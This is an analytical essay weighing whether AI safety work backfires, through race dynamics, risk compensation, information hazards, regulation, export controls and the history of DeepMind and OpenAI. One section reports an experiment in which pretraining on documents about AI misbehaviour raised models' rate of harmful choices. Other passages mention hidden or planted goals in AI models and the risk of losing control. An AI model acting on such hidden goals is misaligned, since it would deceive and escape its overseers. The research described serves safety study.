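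In the model, developers can also change how they divide their computing power. Jensen and colleagues find that with identical developers, cheaper computing makes a disaster more likely exactly when θ is greater than α/β. A funder might want to help a careful developer by paying for some of its computing power. A small subsidy can make the race more dangerous, while a very large one makes it safer because rivals can no longer compete and the winner can afford to spend heavily on safety. Supporting a developer that is only somewhat more worried about safety than its rivals often reduces safety overall. The model assumes that safety improves with computing power in the same mathematical way as performance does, but there is much less evidence for this relationship for safety than for performance.

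Like subsidies, changes to the danger itself can alter a race. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that choose how fast to develop AI while safety knowledge advances at a fixed speed. If the more advanced company gets ahead of safety knowledge, both companies risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. They can *race*, developing as fast as possible, or *pace*, keeping level with safety knowledge and so avoiding the risk.

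When the risk of disaster is low, companies keep racing because the profit from faster progress is worth the danger. When the risk is high, they won't race forever, because even a company whose rival never slows down would gain by slowing down for a while. At intermediate levels of risk, either racing or pacing can last. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, safety knowledge advances at half the companies' top speed. Each company's own progress raises its profit at a rate of 2, and its rival's progress lowers that profit at a rate of 1. Only racing can then last if the disaster rate is below 0.5, and only pacing can last if it is above 1.

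Suppose, with invented numbers, that a new safeguard cuts the disaster rate from 1.2 to 0.4 whenever companies are ahead of safety knowledge. Before the safeguard, the companies kept pace with safety knowledge and faced no risk of disaster. Afterwards, they race ahead of it and face a disaster rate of 0.4 for as long as they do. The safeguard makes disaster more likely even though it works as designed.

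Faster progress in safety knowledge has the opposite effect in this model. If that knowledge advances at 90% of the companies' top speed, pacing is the only lasting pattern whenever the disaster rate is above 0.2, so the companies would pace even with the safeguard in place. By this reasoning, research that helps safety catch up with capabilities is less likely to backfire than a measure that makes it less dangerous for capabilities to run ahead. The model assumes two companies that care only about profit and whose choices do not affect the speed of safety research. Fudenberg and Koh also find that pacing is harder to sustain when companies can hide their most advanced models from each other for longer.

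Competition can also encourage safety. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models companies that use the same AI model in competing products and lose money when it gives toxic or unqualified answers. Competition generally leads these companies to spend more on safety than would maximize their industry's total profit. Tsoy assumes that companies bear the losses from their own models' errors, and leaves out catastrophes, whose harm would fall mostly on others.

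### An experiment on racing

People may respond to risk differently from the companies in these models. For *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited 471 people online to play a racing game, and 340 finished it. The main analysis covers 2,888 decisions by 338 participants.

Each participant ran an imaginary company with one rival. In every round, each player chose either Safe, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps. If both chose Safe, each earned 1 unit of game money, and if both chose Unsafe, each earned 2. If their choices differed, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. After the fifth round, each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player who had gone furthest won 100 units, worth £2.

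The winner could lose everything in a setback. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. A winner in the 60% group who had chosen Unsafe in half the rounds would face a 30% risk.

On average, participants chose Unsafe 64.0% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, 55.8% when it was 60% and 56.4% when it was 90%. The researchers had planned in advance to compare the 60% and 90% groups and found no significant difference. The 10% group chose Unsafe more often, by about a third of a standard deviation, a difference that was only just statistically significant. The researchers added this group later, and it had a different mix of nationalities, so the lower risk may not explain the whole difference.

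A rival's behaviour predicted choices better than the level of risk did. The odds that a participant chose Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the rival had just done so. The effect of falling behind is less certain. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step a participant was ahead went with about 26% lower odds of choosing Unsafe in one version of the analysis, but the effect was not statistically significant in a version that left out first-round choices. Among participants who had just chosen Unsafe, the estimate had the opposite sign. Fernández Domingos and Han looked for these patterns after the data had failed to support their original hypotheses, so the patterns need to be tested on new data.

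The experiment gives little support to the idea that people aim for a fixed amount of risk. If they did, those with a maximum risk of 60% should have chosen Unsafe more often than those with 90%. Estimating roughly from the group averages, extra Unsafe choices cancel only about 3% of the benefit of cutting the maximum risk from 60% to 10%. The cut would lower a typical winner's risk of a setback from 33.5% to 5.6% if behaviour stayed the same, and to 6.4% with the 10% group's actual behaviour.

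That estimate may be too low for AI companies, because participants bore the whole risk themselves and played for a few pounds. If a safety measure encourages one company to move faster, its competitors may also speed up, even if they have not adopted the measure. A study of the first company alone would miss the extra risk from its competitors.

### The team's formula

In the invented case, the team can now include risk compensation in its estimate. The net number of catastrophes that publishing prevents, per million futures, is

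B(1 − c) − t·m

- B is the number of catastrophes the method would prevent if developers did not change their behaviour, which is 100.
- c is the share of this benefit that extra risk-taking cancels. A value between 0 and 1 is a partial offset, 1 is a full offset and anything above 1 is a reversal.
- t is the number of months by which publishing brings dangerous AI forward, which is 0.01.
- m is the value of a month, in catastrophes per million futures. One percentage point equals 10,000.

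Suppose c is 0.3, so that developers lose 30% of the benefit by taking more risks. Publishing then prevents 70 catastrophes instead of 100, before subtracting any that the speed-up causes. It breaks even when 0.01 × m is 70, so m is 7,000, or 0.7 percentage points, compared with 1 percentage point if developers take no extra risks.

The table gives the net effect for the four values of a month that the team took from Gan's model.

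| Scenario | Net effect, c = 0 | Net effect, c = 0.3 | Net effect, c = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed, 75% risk | −108 | −138 | −158 |
| Full speed, 25% risk | −29 | −59 | −79 |
| Full speed, 10% risk | +43 | +13 | −7 |
| Common rule, 6% risk | +76 | +46 | +26 |

Compensation changes the sign only in the 10% scenario, where publishing does net harm if c is above 0.43.

The formula does not cover false reassurance, because c is a share of the method's benefit, and a method that does nothing has no benefit. The team can instead subtract the extra risk directly. If there is a one in five chance that the method does not work, and developers who trust it cause 30 extra catastrophes whether or not it works, the expected benefit is 0.8 × 100 − 30, or 50. Publishing then breaks even at a value of 0.5 percentage points a month.

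Independent tests would give the team a better estimate of the chance that the method works. The team could estimate c by asking developers which uses of their models they would allow only if they had the method.

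## Checking what warnings and publicity set in motion

Publishing the training method would also advertise it. People who never read the paper might hear that reliably obedient AI is close, and some might decide to build it themselves. Warnings can have the same side effect, because it is hard to explain why a technology is dangerous without explaining how powerful it could become.

*Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from spreading true information. One kind is the *attention hazard*, the harm done by drawing attention to an idea or opportunity, even one that is already public. Someone who wants to do harm has many methods to choose from, so pointing out the most powerful ones saves them a long search. For example, if a country's security experts talk mostly about defending against viruses, an enemy may infer that viral weapons are more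 promising than explosives.

Secrecy can backfire too. Bostrom noted that an adversary who discovers an attempt to conceal an idea may conclude that the idea is valuable. *Spycatcher*, a book he thought rather dull, became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it. Bostrom accepted that thinking about existential risk might do more harm than good, but liked to believe that on balance it reduces the risk.

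### Why a warning can recruit competitors

The claim that AI will decide who rules the world gives regulators a reason to restrain it, but also rivals a reason to build it first. A government may join the race even if it fully believes the warnings.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a government expects a 10% chance of catastrophe if it stays out of a race, and a 90% chance that a rival wins safely. If it joins, the extra haste raises the chance of catastrophe to 15%, and each side has a 42.5% chance of winning safely. Count a catastrophe as a loss of 100, a rival's victory as a loss of L, and the government's own victory as no loss. The expected loss is 10 + 0.9L from staying out and 15 + 0.425L from joining, so joining looks better whenever L is above about 10.5.

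A government that sees AI as an ordinary export industry might put L at 2 and stay out. If an essay persuades it that the loser will live under the winner's rule, it might put L at 50 and join. Warning it about accidents may then have little effect, because with L at 50 it would stay out only if joining raised the chance of catastrophe above 40%.

Public opinion may push in the same direction. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026) reports a survey of 9,000 people in nine countries. Those who saw greater risks in AI were also more supportive of military AI, the opposite of what the researchers had expected. The survey does not show that fear causes this support, since people who think AI is powerful may both fear it and want their own army to have it.

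### An essay and a call for a Manhattan Project

On 4 June 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former member of OpenAI's Superalignment team, published *Situational Awareness*, a book-length essay arguing that AGI would arrive as soon as 2027. Lawfare reported that he was also raising millions of dollars for an investment fund based on this thesis.

In the chapter *The Free World Must Prevail*, Aschenbrenner compares a lead of one to three years in superintelligence to the technological advantage of the US-led coalition in the Gulf War, which defeated Iraq's army in a 100-hour ground war. He also argues that staying ahead helps safety, because a country with a two-year lead could stop for six months to make its systems safer, while a country with a two-month lead could not. He considers a safety treaty fanciful, because governments that took AI seriously enough to sign one would also see how much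 they could gain by breaking it.

The chapter also describes how China could catch up, by building power stations and computing clusters faster than the US and by stealing algorithms from poorly secured American companies. This could be an attention hazard, since it shows a competitor which routes are promising and why. But it may also have persuaded American companies to improve their security, which was one of Aschenbrenner's aims.

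The essay soon reached a wider audience. On 23 June, *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (Axios, 2024) summarised its main claims, including that superintelligence would become America's most important national defence project. On 19 November, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* made 32 recommendations. MeriTalk reported that the first was for Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI.

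In 2025, Senator Ted Cruz announced a hearing called "Winning the AI Race". He said the way to beat China was to out-innovate it, not to "saddle AI developers with European-style regulations". *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that this kind of language has weakened regulation in the US and reduced international initiatives to statements of principle.

The order of these events does not show that the essay caused the later ones. The commission's job is to study competition with China, so it might have made the same recommendation without the essay. It can also only advise Congress. Cruz's position may have other causes, such as lobbying by technology companies. The sequence also doesn't show whether Chinese officials learned anything from the essay or the report. Attributing a policy to either document would require evidence such as drafts, testimony or budget decisions that changed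 after officials read it.

### Experiments on warning messages

Experiments can isolate the effect of a message, though usually on ordinary people and over a short time. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments with 10,800 participants in the US and the UK. Some read five news items about existential risk, some read about present harms such as bias and misinformation, and some read about AI's benefits. A control group read nothing.

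The items about existential risk raised ratings of AI's capability to cause such a disaster by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 points in the third. They did not consistently reduce concern about present harms. In the second experiment, they lowered ratings of the impact of present harms by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale, which was just short of statistical significance after correction for multiple tests. In the larger third experiment, the estimated effect was an increase of 0.11 points, which was not significant.

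These results count against the idea that people who worry about extinction stop caring about present harms. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that they do not settle whether funders, regulators and newspapers shift their attention away from those harms.

Experts may be harder to persuade. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 AI researchers and engineers and gave each a randomly chosen passage to read. One passage came from *Situational Awareness*, and another was a news article that did not mention AGI or existential risk. Concern rose slightly after the readings, but the change was not statistically significant. Only 87 people continued past this stage, or about 22 per passage if the groups were equal, so the study could easily have missed a modest effect.

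Warnings about extinction may also be a poor way to win public support. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that those about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise them. Messages about existential risk did worst in every demographic group. The researchers work for campaigning and policy organisations and wanted messages that would mobilise people, so an independent test would be useful.

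A message that leaves most of the public unmoved can still create an attention hazard, because a few officials or investors are enough to start a project. An average over thousands of survey participants would not show this.

Activism might also backfire by turning AI into a partisan issue, a risk that Schmied lists. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) found that Republican officials supported regulation less than Democrats did in 2022 and 2023. But overall support rose, most of the Republicans favoured regulation by 2023, and there was some sign that the gap was narrowing. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found no effect of political ideology on support for regulation across seven countries, but people who saw AI as a high risk were more supportive. These surveys did not randomly assign people to receive warnings, so they cannot show whether warnings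 polarise people.

### When AI models learn from the warnings

Language models learn from enormous amounts of text, including novels about murderous robots and research papers about deceptive AI. A model might learn from this that AI systems are expected to behave badly, and then do so. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested this by training four models that differed only in the text about AI in their training data.

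The models had 6.9 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), which is small by current standards. The researchers filtered most discussion of AI out of one model's training text. For two others, they added invented documents, about 1% of the text, in which AI systems behaved either badly or well. They gave each model thousands of scenarios with two possible actions and recorded how often it chose the harmful one. The scenarios were divided into two sets, and the added documents covered situations from only one of them.

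| Training text | Harmful choices, situations covered | Harmful choices, situations not covered |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Most AI discussion removed | 31% | 22% |
| Bad behaviour added | 51% | 40% |
| Good behaviour added | 9% | 6% |

Documents about bad behaviour therefore had a modest effect that did not extend to new situations. The effect also did not last through *post-training*, the later stage in which developers train a model to be helpful and refuse harmful requests. After that stage, the model trained on extra documents about bad behaviour made fewer harmful choices than the one trained on ordinary text. However, adding such documents only near the end of the earlier training had a lasting harmful effect.

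Schmied doubts that stories of AI doom in training data could matter much, because models train on so much other text and post-training changes them so heavily. The experiment partly supports him, since the researchers used about 5.5 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) to raise the rate of harmful choices by six percentage points. If the effect were proportional to the number of tokens, a 10,000-token essay would add about 0.00001 percentage points. The true effect could be larger if developers repeat the essay or use it late in training.

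Tice and colleagues used simple scenarios and trained each kind of model only once, so more capable models may respond differently. Still, many of the documents that improved behaviour described an AI system considering a harmful action and rejecting it. This suggests that discussing a danger while giving models a good example to learn from is better than staying silent about it.

### The calls to slow down in 2026

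In the summer and autumn of 2026, prominent people called for restraint in AI development rather than a race. In the July letter *Pacing the Frontier*, more than 1,300 computer scientists asked the US government to support international work on ways to control how fast frontier AI advances. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for slower progress so that safety research and institutions could catch up.

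Fudenberg and Koh write that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk soon voiced support. ANI reported in September 2026 that Anthropic had committed to letting outside evaluators work inside the company, and that Altman had promised the same. Some critics, however, warned that government intervention might mainly protect established companies' profits, and ETV Bharat reported the same month that Mark Zuckerberg had implied an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary.

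CBS News and the Associated Press reported in September 2026 that President Trump had said the US was "not going to be putting on brakes" and had vowed never to "stifle" AI.

Such calls could work without government help if the risk is in a middle range. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, companies facing that level of risk may settle into either racing or pacing. A public promise to slow down could then tip them towards pacing if rivals can check that it is being kept, which outside evaluators might make easier.

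By early October, companies had had less than four weeks to act on Amodei's essay. Even if they slow down, publicity may not be the cause, because the July attack on Hugging Face had already given them a reason to be cautious. The clearest evidence of publicity's effect would be a company that delays a model it could safely have kept secret, or a rival that speeds up because others have promised to wait.

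### The case for speaking up

Competitors would probably soon learn most of what many warnings contain anyway. Aschenbrenner himself expected dramatic leaps in AI capability, rising revenue and enormous investments to alert both Washington and Beijing. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) likewise suggests that ChatGPT drew people and money into AI, and that this growth then made more people worry about existential risk. If so, critics who blame the warnings for the investment have cause and effect reversed.

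Staying silent also leaves decisions to people who are already paying attention. Trippenbach and colleagues argue that when the public ranks an issue low, officials and organised interests largely determine policy. Experts have much to learn too. In Field's survey, 63% of the experts had at most heard of *instrumental convergence*, the tendency of AI systems with different goals to seek some of the same things, such as their own survival. Those less familiar with the term tended to be less concerned, although concern may have led people to learn the term.

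These arguments support explaining how AI could go wrong more than they support describing what the winner of a race would gain. Competitors can use a description of those gains even if they ignore the safety recommendations that come with it.

### Questions to ask before publicising a claim

*Who learns something new?* AI companies may learn nothing new from an article in a technical journal, while a speech that repeats it may alert a defence ministry. In the invented case, safety teams need details of how the training method works and when it fails. A headline announcing that obedient AI has arrived would mostly inform people outside those teams.

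The effect of a warning depends on what its audience can do with it. A voter who learns about a danger can ask for protection but usually cannot build a frontier model, while a government or a wealthy investor can do either. Suppose a press campaign for the method has a 2% chance of persuading a new company to join the race, and that the company's entry would bring dangerous AI forward by half a month. In the 10% risk scenario, with 30% of the method's benefit lost to extra risk-taking, this expected speed-up of 0.01 months changes the net effect of publishing from preventing 13 catastrophes per million futures to causing 44.

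If there is an 80% chance that the company would have heard from someone else and joined just as soon without the campaign, only a fifth of this harm counts against the campaign, or about 11 catastrophes per million futures. The net effect of publishing is then about +2. The team should add the campaign only if it would prevent more than 11 catastrophes per million futures, for example by persuading more developers to use the method.

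## Checking the side effects of AI regulation and policy work

Many people who warn about AI want governments to act. In the October 2025 80,000 Hours interview, Karnofsky said he sees no way to reduce the risk from AI to a low level without government policy, because high assurance would require ending the race and making everyone follow the same rules. He also thinks most policy work has close to a 50% chance of doing harm, because nearly every policy either centralises power over AI or disperses it, and both can be dangerous.

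### Fewer developers or more

If only a few companies build the most advanced AI, a regulator has fewer to inspect, and the companies can more easily agree to slow down. They may also race less. In Gan's model of racing companies, each company puts 11% of its computing power into capability research when there are two companies, 50% when there are three, and 95%, the most the model allows, when there are four or five.

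But each of those few companies holds more power. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* describes a future in which the leading projects run millions of superintelligent systems. If these systems replace human workers, most people would lose much of their economic and political influence, and a tiny group could control the systems with no effective oversight.

Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who leads the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Georgetown University think tank, discussed this trade-off with 80,000 Hours in November 2025. She sees why people worried about extinction want fewer developers, but she objects that small, very powerful groups have usually been bad for everyone else. She also doubts that spreading AI as widely as possible is the answer. Each extra developer with a powerful model might misuse it, let someone steal it or join a race.

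Spreading knowledge may have a different effect from adding companies. In Gan's model, if every company published its capability research immediately, none could get ahead, and all would slow to the pace that is best for them as a group. Real companies publish late and keep some findings private, and what they publish also reaches foreign rivals. The model covers only the danger of AI escaping control, so it leaves out people who would use the published research to do harm.

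Whether centralising power is worthwhile depends on how likely each danger is. In the interview with Toner, Wiblin said that similarly well-informed people put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control over AI anywhere from 0.1% to 50%. Suppose, with otherwise invented numbers, that a licensing law leaves only a few developers. It cuts the risk of losing control by a fifth but raises the risk that a small group seizes power from 10% to 15%. If both outcomes are equally bad, the reduction in total risk, in percentage points, is:

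- 0.2 × 50 − 5 = 5, if the risk of losing control is 50%
- 0.2 × 0.1 − 5 = −4.98, if it is 0.1%

The law's expected benefit equals its expected harm when the risk of losing control is 25%. If a seizure of power is only half as bad as losing control, that threshold falls to 12.5%. So two people who agree about everything the law would do can still disagree about whether to pass it.

Some measures reduce both dangers. Wiblin's example was research that finds hidden goals in AI models, which could expose both goals that arose by accident and a secret loyalty planted by someone trying to seize power. Toner suggested making companies disclose more, bringing technical experts into government, and strengthening defences against cyberattacks and biological threats. She added that people who think power must be concentrated should plan how to limit it and later disperse it.

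### How rules can protect large companies

A law can unintentionally reduce the number of developers, because some compliance costs are the same for every company. Suppose a safety plan, an audit and the lawyers to handle them cost $10 million a year. A company with $20 billion in revenue spends 0.05% of it on compliance, while one with $100 million spends 10%.

Different rules in different states may add to this burden. In *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, Keith (2026) reports that Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group, argued that inconsistent rules could be especially costly for smaller businesses. His group also estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, but this is poor evidence about small companies. According to Broadband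 Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), about $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, and the estimate rests on the group's own assumptions.

Lawmakers try to spare small companies by setting thresholds. Utah's HB 286, a 2026 bill, would have covered developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Those with at least $500 million in annual revenue would have had the heaviest duties, including publishing safety plans and reporting incidents within 15 days (Broadband Breakfast, *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, 2026). For a company that has just reached $500 million, $10 million in compliance costs would be 2% of revenue.

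Illinois's SB 315 also has a $500 million revenue threshold. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US House of Representatives, uses the same computing threshold as Utah's. A computing threshold on its own can give a young company that trains one very large model the same duties as a large, established one. A revenue threshold exempts the young company, but also exempts a well-funded developer that has a dangerous model and no revenue.

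How much an exemption matters depends on the risk. Karnofsky pointed out that if three of ten companies with similar models make theft impossible, a government that wants a model can steal it from one of the other seven. A rule requiring protection against theft therefore loses much of its value if it exempts any company with an equally capable model. But protection against sabotage is useful even if only three companies have it, because the world then has three sources of reliable AI.

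*Regulatory capture* occurs when a regulator serves the companies it oversees rather than the public. In October 2025, David Sacks, the White House's AI and crypto adviser, accused Anthropic of pursuing regulatory capture through fear-mongering and blamed it for state rules that he said were damaging startups. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, replied that startups were among the company's most important customers. He also pointed out that SB 53, a California transparency law Anthropic had supported, exempted companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue.

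Amodei's first point does not fully answer the charge. Most startups buy access to models instead of training their own, so Anthropic could want them to do well and still gain from rules that hold back a new competitor. His second point is stronger, since a new competitor would not face the heaviest duties until it was large.

Anthropic and OpenAI backed two California measures on outside checks of AI systems, SB 813 and AB 1405. Large developers might support such measures to burden competitors, because the measures cost them little, or because they believe the measures make AI safer. We can't tell which from their support alone. Knowing what an audit costs a newcomer and whether established companies influence the choice of auditors would be more informative.

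The industry has not always got its way. Schruers's group asked Connecticut's governor to veto SB 5, a broad AI bill, but he signed it. Utah's bill passed a House committee without dissent, then failed in the state Senate after the White House called it "unfixable". Its Republican sponsor, Doug Fiefia, plans to reintroduce it.

*Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025) makes a different charge, that AI companies and safety organisations have taken over deciding how much risk is acceptable. It cites Chauncey Starr, a pioneer of risk analysis for nuclear power, who thought that in a democracy experts should measure risks and society's representatives should decide which ones to accept. The paper argues that developers use talk of an arms race and extinction to justify weaker standards, especially for military AI. By this reasoning, a safety group could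 contribute to regulatory capture just by persuading a regulator to adopt limits that developers wrote for themselves.

### Export controls and rival supply chains

The US restricts sales to China of advanced AI chips and of the machines that make them. These controls are meant to slow China's progress in AI, but they may also encourage China to build its own chip industry, which the US could not cut off later.

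In her 80,000 Hours interview, Toner argued that this risk depends on whether the buyer can find a substitute. A ban on selling light bulbs to a country would achieve little, because the country could buy them elsewhere. But only one company, in the Netherlands, makes the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced chips. Controls on these machines slow the growth of China's chip industry and so keep China dependent on American chips.

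Controls on the chips themselves are more likely to backfire, because they give Chinese buyers a reason to support local manufacturers. In 2025 the Chinese government blocked imports of some Nvidia chips that Washington was debating whether to sell, which fits the view that China now puts self-reliance ahead of access to American chips. Toner thought the block might also be a bargaining tactic, and noted that some Americans had responded by arguing for more sales.

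The controls also seem to have changed less than critics claim. China had assumed since at least 2015 that the US would cut it off and that it needed its own suppliers. US action against the Chinese companies ZTE and Huawei confirmed this before the main chip controls began. Toner therefore thinks the machine controls had little extra effect on China's plans, and that the effect of the chip controls is debatable. She also rejected the claim that China would supply the United Arab Emirates with advanced chips if the US did not, because China cannot make enough of them.

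This evidence shows more about China's intentions than about its output. Judging whether the controls sped up China's chip industry would require an estimate of how many advanced chips it would have produced without them. Controlling chips while neglecting chipmaking machines looks like the worst combination, because it raises demand for Chinese chips without limiting the means of making them. Toner worried that this was happening, since officials had granted many licences for the machines while the public debate was about chips.

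The political debate has since moved towards tighter controls. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a bipartisan push to put stricter limits in the annual defence bill, amid allegations that a data centre company in Singapore had helped supply restricted chips to China. Such smuggling weakens the controls, but it also reduces China's need to make its own chips.

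Export controls affect the balance of power among friendly countries too. Wiblin suggested that if almost all computing power for AI is in the US, countries such as the UK and Australia become vulnerable to American pressure. Toner thought that was probably right, but said she had not considered it much.

### Weak measures and the chance of stronger ones

A measure that does little harm directly can still backfire if it uses up the political will for a better one. Suppose a voluntary agreement lowers the risk of catastrophe by 1 percentage point, and a binding law would lower it by a further 10 points. Without the agreement, the law has a 20% chance of passing, so the expected reduction is 2 points. With the agreement, the expected reduction is 1 point plus 10 times the law's new chance of passing. The agreement does net harm if it lowers that chance below 10%.

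The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is a possible case. President Trump signed it on 29 September 2026 with the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. It describes four layers of protection: controls on each company's models, an internal team that checks them, an outside auditor, and an independent board committee that oversees the results. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord does not establish a common auditor or testing method. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves".

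Homeland Security Newswire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* gives the view of a former official at CFIUS, the US committee that reviews foreign investment for security risks. Agreements that CFIUS makes with companies must be effective, verifiable and enforceable. In the Accord, the companies say only that they "believe" each of them "should" adopt the four layers, though they promise that they "will" meet regularly and set standards. The Accord sets no penalties, and Gan finds that the audits would not change the speed of development.

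So far, the Accord does not seem to have prevented a law. According to its text, turning the four layers into law may make sense over time. Democrats won both houses of Congress in the November elections. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cites an exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. The law firm expects the new majorities to press for rules on frontier models, although a Republican president makes the outcome uncertain.

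An earlier example also counts against the worry. In 2023, the Biden administration secured voluntary commitments from AI companies, and Biden then issued an order placing mandatory requirements on developers. But we can't tell from either case what would have happened without the voluntary agreement. Congress might have moved faster in autumn 2026 without the Accord.

A law can block stronger measures more directly by overriding them. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports on a House draft that a safety group thought did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. The draft would have made states wait three years to do more, which Fiefia called "a lifetime in AI". The later FRONTIER Act would have barred states from adding obligations on risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. In November, one of its sponsors, Lori Trahan,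 released a revised outline that would let states keep laws that are more protective.

Her revision makes the bill less likely to block stronger rules, but it also keeps the differences between states that Schruers says cost small companies the most. Fixing one side effect may therefore worsen another.

### Three questions to ask about a policy

1. *Who gains power?* The answer may be the government itself. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) objected to a confidential process that gives federal officials priority access to frontier AI systems. Unless the framework is public, outsiders cannot tell what officials may do with that access.

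2. *Who can repeal it?* Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office. As PPC Land recounts, he then revived the idea of reviewing models before release in June 2026, as a voluntary scheme. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all called the new order an important step. A president can cancel an order with a signature, while repealing a law usually takes both houses of Congress as well. Easy repeal makes a good measure fragile but limits the damage from a bad one.

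3. *What happens if the next government uses it?* Karnofsky warned that giving a government more options is not neutral, because nobody knows who will be in power later or what they will want. An agency that can refuse a licence for a dangerous model can also refuse one to a company whose owner has criticised the president.

In the invented case, a senator asks the team to support a bill that would require large developers to use its training method and let a federal agency check whose instructions their models follow. The team expects the bill to prevent 40 catastrophes per million futures. But a later government could order the agency to make the models obey its own officials. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a government willing to do this takes office while the law is in force. Suppose also that the law would let such a government seize power in 300 of every million futures in which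 it takes office. If a seizure of power counts as a catastrophe, the bill would cause an expected 0.2 × 300 = 60 catastrophes per million futures, 20 more than it prevents.

If the law expired after two years unless Congress renewed it, the chance of such misuse might fall to 5% and the expected harm to 15 catastrophes per million futures. The bill would then do more good than harm as long as it still prevented more than 15.

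## Testing the worries against history: did the AI safety movement speed up AI?

The AI safety movement is a loose network of researchers, writers and donors who worry about advanced AI. Schmied notes that it contributed to the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. Some critics therefore think the movement has already made dangerous AI arrive sooner.

We can test whether the AI safety movement sped up AI by listing the main episodes in which it may have done so and estimating when the advances in each would have come without it. The difference in months, multiplied by the value of a month's delay, gives a rough measure of the harm, which can be compared with whatever the movement did to make AI safer.

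The timing of a product is only a rough guide to the timing of AGI. In online debates, one participant found it plausible that making AI look a year more advanced today brings powerful AI forward by half a year, because other things also drive progress. Another thought that releasing a product like ChatGPT early could bring powerful AI forward by more than the product itself was brought forward, because it attracts money and talent sooner and these gains compound.

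### DeepMind's first investor

DeepMind started in London in 2010. A book review of *The Infinity Machine*, Sebastian Mallaby's history of the company, recounts how two of its founders, Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, went to America to raise money. At the Singularity Summit, a convention for people who expected machines to surpass human intelligence, Legg introduced Hassabis to Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI. Yudkowsky introduced both men to Peter Thiel, who became DeepMind's first investor.

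Another *Book review* of Mallaby's history reports that Thiel was comfortable investing in DeepMind in 2010 partly because the idea was contrarian. He had stopped by late 2012 because DeepMind had become too expensive and mainstream for him. If such companies were mainstream by then, someone else would probably have funded one. The introduction may therefore have brought DeepMind forward by about two years, and AI as a whole by less. But the founders might have found another backer within months, or given up.

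In February 2023, Sam Altman of OpenAI wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky "has IMO done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". He said Yudkowsky had interested many people in AGI, helped DeepMind get funding when few took the idea seriously, and been critical to the decision to start OpenAI. Altman knew firsthand how OpenAI began, but he was also needling an opponent. The newsletter Smoking Robot (2023), which quotes the remark, says Yudkowsky had more or less blamed Altman and his peers for humanity's coming end.

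### OpenAI and the $30 million grant

Altman and Elon Musk founded OpenAI as a nonprofit in 2015. According to *Anthropic's leading researchers acted as moderate accelerationists* (Remmelt Ellen, 2025), they did this because they distrusted DeepMind, which Google had bought the year before. Musk reportedly got the idea at an AI safety conference in Puerto Rico. The fear that a single company would control AGI thus led them to start a competitor that was also trying to build it.

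Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about AI, quotes an email that became public through Musk's later lawsuit against Altman. On 1 October 2022, Altman wrote to OpenAI's board that he wanted to release a model about as capable as GPT-3 that people could run on their own computers, before a rival did. He thought this would discourage others from releasing similar models and make it harder for new projects to get funding. OpenAI had been founded seven years earlier to prevent a monopoly, and it was now considering how to keep competitors out. The email is evidence of Altman's intentions, but it doesn't show what effect such a release would have had. ChatGPT, which OpenAI released two months later, attracted competitors.

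In 2017, Open Philanthropy granted OpenAI $30 million, and Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board. OpenAI already existed, so the grant should be judged by comparing OpenAI with the money and the board member to OpenAI without them, though critics sometimes blame the grant for everything OpenAI did afterwards. The grant was equal to only 3% of the $1 billion that Microsoft later invested. The movement may have helped OpenAI more by giving it a good reputation. If the movement had condemned the project from the start, some talented people might have seen building AGI the way others see working for a tobacco company.

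### Safety researchers and the scaling of GPT

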